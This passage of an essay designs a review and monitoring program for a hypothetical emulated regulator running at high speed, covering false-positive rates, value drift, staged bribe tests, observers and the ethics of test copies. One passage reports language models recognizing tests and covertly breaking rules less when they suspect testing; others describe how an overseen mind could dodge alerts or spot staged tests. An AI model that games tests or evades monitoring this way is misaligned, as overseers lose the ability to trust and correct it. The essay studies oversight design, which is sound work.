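With a false positive rate of 1 percent, 100 reviews would wrongly flag about 63 percent of fit officials at least once. To keep that share below 10 percent, each review would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. The following table shows the trade-off over 100 subjective years, assuming that reviews wrongly flag 1 percent of fit officials and never miss a fault:

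| Subjective time between reviews | Number of reviews | Average time a fault goes unseen | Fit officials wrongly flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5 | 10 years | 5% |
| 5 years | 20 | 2.5 years | 18% |
| 1 year | 100 | 6 months | 63% |
| 1 month | 1,200 | 2 weeks | almost 100% |

At a speed ratio of 100, all these mistakes would happen within one calendar year. If a flag led only to a longer conversation, most officials could put up with one or two in a century. But if operators restored an earlier save after every flag, yearly reviews would cause most fit officials to lose some of their memories needlessly.

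Reviewers who check an official more often can be more lenient each time. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, the strict test catches 80 percent of spies but flags 16 percent of innocent people, while the lenient one catches 20 percent and flags about 0.4 percent. A strict test every six subjective years and a lenient test every year would both take an average of 4.5 years to catch a spy. But over a century, the strict tests would wrongly flag about 95 percent of loyal officials at least once, and the lenient tests about a third.

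As with repeated polygraphs, this advantage disappears if the same errors recur in each test, so reviewers would have to vary the kind of evidence they collect. Otherwise, every year the same spy may pass the lenient test and the same few loyal officials may fail it.

### Drift and growth

An official can change without becoming less fit. People in the 50-year American study generally became calmer, tidier, more considerate and more responsible. On a scale of mature personality, 58.7 percent had increased by more than measurement error would normally explain, and about 2 percent had decreased. Reviewers who treated any large difference from a person's teenage self as a warning sign would have flagged many people who had matured.

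Suppose an emulated official who enforces trade sanctions comes to believe, after 30 subjective years, that the sanctions are cruel and ineffective. This could be growth, if experience has taught the official something the government has overlooked, or drift, if the official has spent those years talking mostly to people who share one point of view. Because the belief is the same either way, reviewers would have to examine how the official arrived at it and what the official did next. An official who openly reports the disagreement and keeps following lawful instructions is easier to trust than one who quietly stops enforcing the rules.

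Reviewers could also ask whether the official approves of the change. In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post about making AI safe by having it imitate a particular person, one commenter expected a sped-up copy to diverge quickly, since people's values already shift over ten years. The author replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so divergence isn't necessarily bad.

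The commenter objected that this approval is mostly circular. People judge their present values by those same values, so they naturally approve of them, and they tend to justify past decisions in retrospect. The commenter thought a better test would be whether the earlier self would have approved of the later one. The author answered that his would have, but he was relying on his present self to report the earlier self's opinion. Another worry in the discussion was that a person might change so much over hundreds of years that the original would be horrified.

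The objection is strong when applied to an official. Someone who has gradually become corrupt may sincerely approve of the change, believing they have become more realistic. Even real approval from the earlier self would not show that the official was fit, because officials exercise power on behalf of other people. A government could reasonably remove an official whose values had changed in a way that both the earlier and later selves welcomed but the public did not.

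If reviewers compare an official only with the results of the last check-in, they may accept a series of small changes that they would have rejected all at once. If they tolerate a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation at each review, an official who keeps moving in the same direction could be five standard deviations from the starting point after 20 reviews without ever having failed one. Reviewers therefore also need to compare the official with the version first appointed, allowing for what the official has learned since.

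Operators could run the copy of the official saved on the day of appointment and ask this earlier self to judge the later one's conduct. The earlier self might reject sound conclusions because it lacks the later self's 100 years of experience. Someone would first have to summarize those years for it, and that should not be the later self, who would know exactly which arguments the earlier self finds persuasive.

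## A reliability program for an emulated official, worked through

Most published ideas about trusting emulations rely on emulations being easy to copy. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society run by emulations, Hanson (2016) expects them to accept being placed in simulations they cannot tell from reality. Short-lived copies could also audit private files. A copy of a police officer, for example, could read someone's records, report only the violations and then end.

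In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, Hanson doubts that operators could cheaply keep large numbers of copies loyal to the same values. Copies that do different jobs may develop different values, and the differences could be expensive to detect. Minds chosen for strong loyalty might also be less mentally agile, which would be a serious drawback in an official.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) has the most detailed procedures. It examines how an institution staffed by AI systems, possibly including emulations, could keep the same values for a very long time. Such an institution could keep testing its staff as they learned, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. According to the paper, some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds.

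Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes adjusting an emulation's motives with digital equivalents of drugs, and designing institutions to keep emulations in check. Sandberg has paid more attention to what people would owe emulations. *Can software suffer?*, a publisher's summary of one of his papers, discusses when it would be acceptable to end or revive one. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* covers safety review and oversight as general principles.

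None of these works bases a scheme on a personnel reliability program. The design that follows is therefore an extrapolation from the earlier cases.

### The director and her standard

Suppose a government emulates an experienced bank supervisor and appoints her director of its financial regulator. She runs at 100 times human speed because many of the trading firms she oversees employ fast emulations. Biological reviewers check in with her every Monday, and she experiences about 1.9 years between check-ins. Copies of her lead nine other agencies.

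The standard she must meet would still cover competence, health, loyalty and judgment. Loyalty would mean faithfulness to the law that created the agency, not to the ministers who appointed her or the operators who can switch her off. Reviewers would have to have no reasonable doubt about her, and they would need written examples of which doubts are reasonable. Without examples, they might apply the standard as unevenly as the nuclear commanders whom GAO visited in the early 1990s did.

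*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that loyalty would be easier to test by checking whether an official knows what the authority above her would want and intends to do it, rather than by comparing all her values with an ideal. Reviewers could show the director 20 cases that an appeals court has decided but not yet announced, and ask her to predict the rulings. Her own decisions would then show whether she applies the law as she understands it. If she predicts the rulings well but keeps favoring one bank, she isn't doing so out of ignorance of the law.

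Under this standard, she could tell legislators that a rule was foolish as long as she enforced it. That would avoid the mistake the Air Force made with Major Hering, who lost his career for asking a reasonable question. The standard would not protect her from a government that controlled the court and used it to redefine disloyalty, much as Ecuador's Congress stretched the meaning of "mental incapacity" to remove a president.

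### Two baselines

Reviewers should compare the director both with her biological original, to check that the emulation is accurate, and with herself on the day she took office.

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose a broad set of standard tests for comparing an emulation with the original, including remembering a series of numbers, sorting cards when the rule changes without warning, and recalling personal memories. Examiners would have to test the original before the destructive scan. The emulation's results should match even where the original did poorly, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

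Linssen and Koene expect uploading itself to change a person's desires and goals, so they suggest testing the emulation immediately afterward, before new experiences add to the change. That test is a good starting point for measuring drift, but if it were the only baseline, reviewers would treat any copying fault as part of the director's normal self. Running for a long time at too low a level of detail might also damage her, so examiners should repeat the comparison with the original every few subjective years.

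Restarts would let examiners measure how much an official's test scores vary when the official has not changed, which no personnel office has ever been able to do. They could give one memory test to 40 copies from the same save, with slight differences in timing and questioner. Suppose the scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 4. If they follow a bell curve, about one in 15 would be 44 or lower by chance, so a later score of 44 would be weak evidence that the official had changed. A score of 38 or lower would happen by chance only about once in 740 tests.

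These tests would reveal almost nothing about loyalty, since an accurate copy of a corrupt banker would pass them all. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. If the government ranked agency heads by their scores, it would repeat the mistake that gave Malmstrom's missile officers a reason to cheat. Examiners should record why they accepted each doubtful result, something commanders had failed to do in some of the files GAO read.

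### A clock that can wait

The director's timetable has to follow subjective time. Humans cannot see her every subjective month, but software and other emulations can:

| Check | Subjective interval | Calendar interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software scans her records | 1 day | 14 minutes |
| An emulated supervisor talks with her | 1 month | 7 hours |
| An emulated examiner from outside the agency interviews her | 6 months | 44 hours |
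| Biological reviewers hold a check-in | 1.9 years | 1 week |
| Biological reviewers compare her with the person they appointed | 9.6 years | 5 weeks |

When clearance investigators fell behind, officials lengthened the interval between investigations, and people with overdue reviews kept working. No earlier program could limit how much people changed during a backlog, but the director's operators could do so by automatically slowing her to human speed whenever a check-in was late. If the reviewers needed two more weeks, she would live through two weeks instead of 3.8 years.

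Her agency would still be running at full speed, though, and its staff would press the reviewers to finish. USIS allegedly released unread files when it needed to meet revenue targets, and tired reviewers might clear a regulator without reading her file to get her back to work. Their attention might also slip because they would complete 52 check-ins a year on someone who was nearly always fit. The government could occasionally plant a discrepancy in a file to check whether they were still reading.

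The director would also need a fixed term. Hanson expects emulated minds to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. At the director's speed, that would be a few calendar years.

### Alerts between check-ins

Some events should prompt a review before Monday, such as a private channel to a bank she supervises, a sudden reversal in a major case, a search through files unrelated to her work, or an attempt to change her own speed, backups or software.

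Alerts based on a complete log of her work could avoid a delay like the one in Jack Teixeira's case, when supervisors held back what they had seen. To limit the intrusion, a short-lived copy of an outside auditor could read the log and report only violations, as Hanson suggests for police work.

If the director sends 30 messages on each of about 500 working days, the log will contain 15,000 messages by Monday. Software would produce 150 false alerts a week if it wrongly flagged one message in 100, or 15 if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000. An examiner running at the director's speed would have to sort the alerts, because some might be more than a subjective year old by the time the human reviewers saw them.

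An alert should at first restrict only the powers it concerns. For instance, the examiner could require a human signature before the director closes a bank but let her carry on with other work. This would avoid the Air Force's practice of taking technicians off nuclear duty over a dental filling. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that supervisors don't need to understand everything an experienced agent does if they can prevent catastrophic acts.

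But a director who learned which events raised an alert could avoid them, just as drug users are less likely to be caught if they use a drug that laboratories don't test for. Reviewers could keep part of the list of these events secret and change it from time to time.

### Observers who live at her speed

Suppose three emulated observers, copied from three different people, work beside the director at her speed and report privately to the human reviewers. She has no say over their careers. They also don't have to fill her post if she leaves, so they avoid the conflict of interest faced by a nuclear commander who has to keep a crew staffed.

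The observers could still keep silent, as people did at Bangor and Malmstrom, because nearly two years in one office is long enough to become friends. It is also long enough for them to hear the same arguments from the banks that the director hears. If she gradually decides that banks need little supervision, they may come to agree and honestly report that her judgment is as good as ever.

Adding more observers would not solve this. Suppose each of the three has a 70 percent chance of reporting a real decline, independently of the others. All three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But if there is also a 30 percent chance that the whole group has drifted with her and so would not notice the decline, they would miss it about 32 percent of the time. Ten observers would still miss it about 30 percent of the time.

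Varying how much the observers have experienced would help. Operators could keep one observer paused for most of the week, until a few subjective days before the check-in. That observer would not have drifted with the group but would depend on someone's summary of the past two years. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving several fresh copies different summaries, with the arguments in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, reviewers would know to be cautious.

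Most of the observers should be copies of people other than the director. Earlier copies of the director herself might understand her best, but Hanson expects copies of one person to trust each other more than relatives do now, and thinks their society would need strong policies against favoritism. The observers would need reviews too, and biological humans would have to carry out at least some of those.

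### Accounting for the weekly gap

The nuclear program's rule for unobserved people calls for a plan before the gap and enough checking afterward to cover all of it. The observers, alerts and timetable would form the director's plan. On Monday, the reviewers would use counterparts of the checks in the nuclear manual:

| Nuclear program | The director |
|---|---|
| Personal interview | Interview at human speed |
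| Medical records and drug screening | Repeated fidelity tests and a search for changes to her software |
| Contact with an employer or previous supervisor | Private interviews with the observers |
| Service records | A random sample of her messages and decisions |
| Criminal and credit checks | A search for hidden accounts, copies or computing power |

The reviewers could not read everything. At one minute each, 15,000 messages would take about six people a full work week. If reviewers read a random 5 percent, and 20 messages show that the director is favoring a bank, they have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. If only five messages show it, the chance falls to 23 percent. They might also see the evidence and fail to act on it, as Teixeira's supervisors did.

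Saved copies would let the reviewers interview the director as she was months earlier, which no commander can do with a human officer like the Air Force lieutenant. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save themselves at least every five subjective minutes. One save a month would be enough here, giving the reviewers 23 between check-ins. If the director seemed different on Monday, they could start the save from the middle of the period and ask it the same questions. They would use the answers to decide which half to search next, and after about five interviews they would know in which month she changed.

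The search works only if the change was lasting and the interviews are accurate. If each interview gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, all five will be right only 59 percent of the time. The search could also miss a temporary lapse. If an official was reckless for a single month and reviewers chose two monthly saves at random to interview, they would have only about a 9 percent chance of choosing the save from that month.

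### Testing a copy

Reviewers could also start a copy from the director's latest save and have a simulated banker offer it a bribe. The copy would have all her memories and believe it was the director at work. The real director would never learn what the banker said, so she could not rehearse for the next test or pass the details to a colleague, the way the officers at Malmstrom shared test answers.

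Reviewers could repeat the scene to estimate how often the director would accept a bribe, which nobody can do with a human official. Suppose 20 copies get the same offer, with small variations, and one accepts. If she has a 5 percent chance of accepting any given bribe, she has a 40 percent chance of accepting at least one of ten. But one acceptance in 20 trials is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent. Many respected officials might also accept an occasional bribe if people offered them enough. Reviewers would have to decide before the test what rate they would tolerate.

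Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect they are in a simulation and therefore behave especially well. If reviewers staged nine bribe offers for every real one and the director could not tell them apart, each offer she accepted would have a 90 percent chance of exposing her.

This deterrent disappears if she can recognize a test. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers at least as capable as their subject should notice any clue that would give the test away. The director has far more thinking time than her biological reviewers, but they could pause the copy and spend a week preparing one staged afternoon. Even so, they could not easily forge a foreign bank's cryptographic signature or fake a friendship that took two subjective years to form, so a director who took bribes only from old friends might pass every test.

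AI systems already present this difficulty. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that language models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and that they covertly broke rules less often when they thought so. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report described models' ability to distinguish tests from real use as increasingly common. An emulation's good behavior in a test it recognizes would likewise be weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. But the rates found in AI models do not carry over to emulations, because AI models learn very differently from people.

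### What reviewers would owe the copies

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that tests an emulation called Emma by repeatedly making her believe she has escaped into the real world. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company wrongs her, including deception, surveillance and destruction.

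They doubt that backups or consent would fix this. Keeping backups might reduce wrongful destruction, but it would create more people whom someone might later destroy. Emma cannot give informed consent to a process that depends on deceiving her.

The director is in a better position than Emma, whom the company built from thousands of brain scans and shaped before she could agree to anything. The director's original was an adult who could consider the terms before the scan. *Shulman On Superorgs* points out that copies can agree to terms before they are created. The original could accept unannounced tests in general, as members of the nuclear program agree to let officials search their records. But a copy that discovers it is in a test and has an hour left may no longer agree. Bradley and Saad warn that consent at one time does not guarantee consent later, and it is hard to see why the director's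 earlier agreement should bind a person who now objects.

People disagree about how much such a copy would lose. Shulman suggests that, on some views of identity, replacing an emulation with a copy from the night before is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and makes an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. The comparison with a forgotten night is more convincing for a copy that lives for an afternoon than for one that spends two years in a simulated office. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as saying it is better to assume that emulated people really feel, even if we have doubts.

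Operators could let the copies retire instead of deleting them. Hanson expects running costs to be roughly proportional to speed, so a copy at human speed would need a hundredth of the director's hardware. Five test copies a week would add up to 260 in a year, which at human speed would together need 2.6 times her hardware. At a hundredth of human speed they would need less than 3 percent of it, but the outside world would seem to them to move 100 times faster than it does to a human. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg asked whether emulations would have a right to live in real time, so that they could interact properly with the rest of society.

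These drawbacks are a reason to keep tests few and short, whichever view of identity is right. Reviewers should offer a staged bribe to 20 copies only when they have a specific suspicion.

### Suspension, appeal and return

If reviewers find good evidence of a problem, they can have the director paused or slowed to human speed. A two-week pause would spare her the wait, but she would return to an agency that had moved on by 3.8 subjective years. She also could not answer questions or instruct a lawyer while paused. Slowing her would usually be better, except in an emergency or when she asks to be paused.

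A suspension can amount to removal even if nobody proves anything, as Judge Newman argued about hers. To avoid this, reviewers could have ten calendar days to reinstate the director or begin formal removal. Even ten days would be 2.7 years for her agency, so it would need a deputy ready to take over. As in the Air Force's program, a mistaken suspension would still burden other people.

Anyone who controlled the pause could use it against a regulator they disliked. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openness would make emulation technology safer if the computers running it can be secured, but might make it more dangerous if they cannot. It is also uncertain whether the director's computers can be secured. A bank that broke into them could stop her, or alter her mind so that reviewers removed her. Two operators from separate organizations should have to approve every pause, edit or restoration,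 much as two people must act together to launch a nuclear missile.

The missile lieutenant could appeal only within her chain of command, and Newman's colleagues were both witnesses and judges. The director should be able to see the evidence, bring her own expert, and appeal to judges who took no part in the review. Reviewers therefore could not remove her based only on a verdict from a "safe", Hanson's term for a sealed system in which copies examine secrets and return only a yes or no. A safe might protect confidential bank files, but she could not rebut a verdict that came without reasons. She could also call an archived copy of herself from the day of a disputed decision to testify about what she knew and intended at the time.

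If she won, she would return with a clean record. If operators had repaired a fault in her mind, she would need a new baseline, because the old one would describe someone slightly different. She should also keep her memories unless she agreed to lose them, so that she would have less reason than the pilots to hide her next symptom.

### One finding, ten vacancies

Because copies of the director head nine other agencies, a mistake about her could affect all ten. Suppose each weekly check-in has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding a fit official unfit. Among ten unrelated officials, reviewers would remove one by mistake about every five weeks, and would very rarely remove several at once. If the ten copies share whatever misleads the reviewers, the average number of mistakes is the same, but reviewers have a 2 percent chance each week of removing all ten. If errors are independent from week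 to week, that would happen about once a year.

A missed fault could affect every copy in the same way. A test that missed 20 percent of unfit officials would catch eight out of ten unrelated ones on average. If the ten were copies that shared both the fault and the ability to hide it, the test would have a one-in-five chance of catching none of them.

When the Air Force suspended missile officers at Malmstrom, the remaining crews could work extra shifts. A government that lost the heads of ten agencies at once would have no such reserve, and its reviewers would be under enormous pressure to reverse the finding, even if it was correct.

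Reviewers should establish when the fault arose before they extend a finding to the other copies. They could run and test the last save that all ten copies share. If it showed the fault, the other nine would probably have it too. If it didn't, the director had probably changed while running the regulator, and each of the others would need its own review. The longer the copies had spent in different jobs, the less reviewers could infer about the rest from a fault in one.

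Appointing different people from the start would be safer. If copies of any one person could head no more than two of the ten agencies, at most two agencies would lose their leaders to a single error. The government would lose some of the uniformity that Shulman thought useful, but it would have more unrelated emulations to serve as observers and deputies.

Operators have alternatives to much of this review. They could restore an earlier copy of the director at fixed intervals, as Shulman suggests, but she would lose what she had learned since that copy was made. They could also inspect her mental states directly, although Linssen and Koene note that nobody can yet generally decode what neurons' electrical spikes mean.
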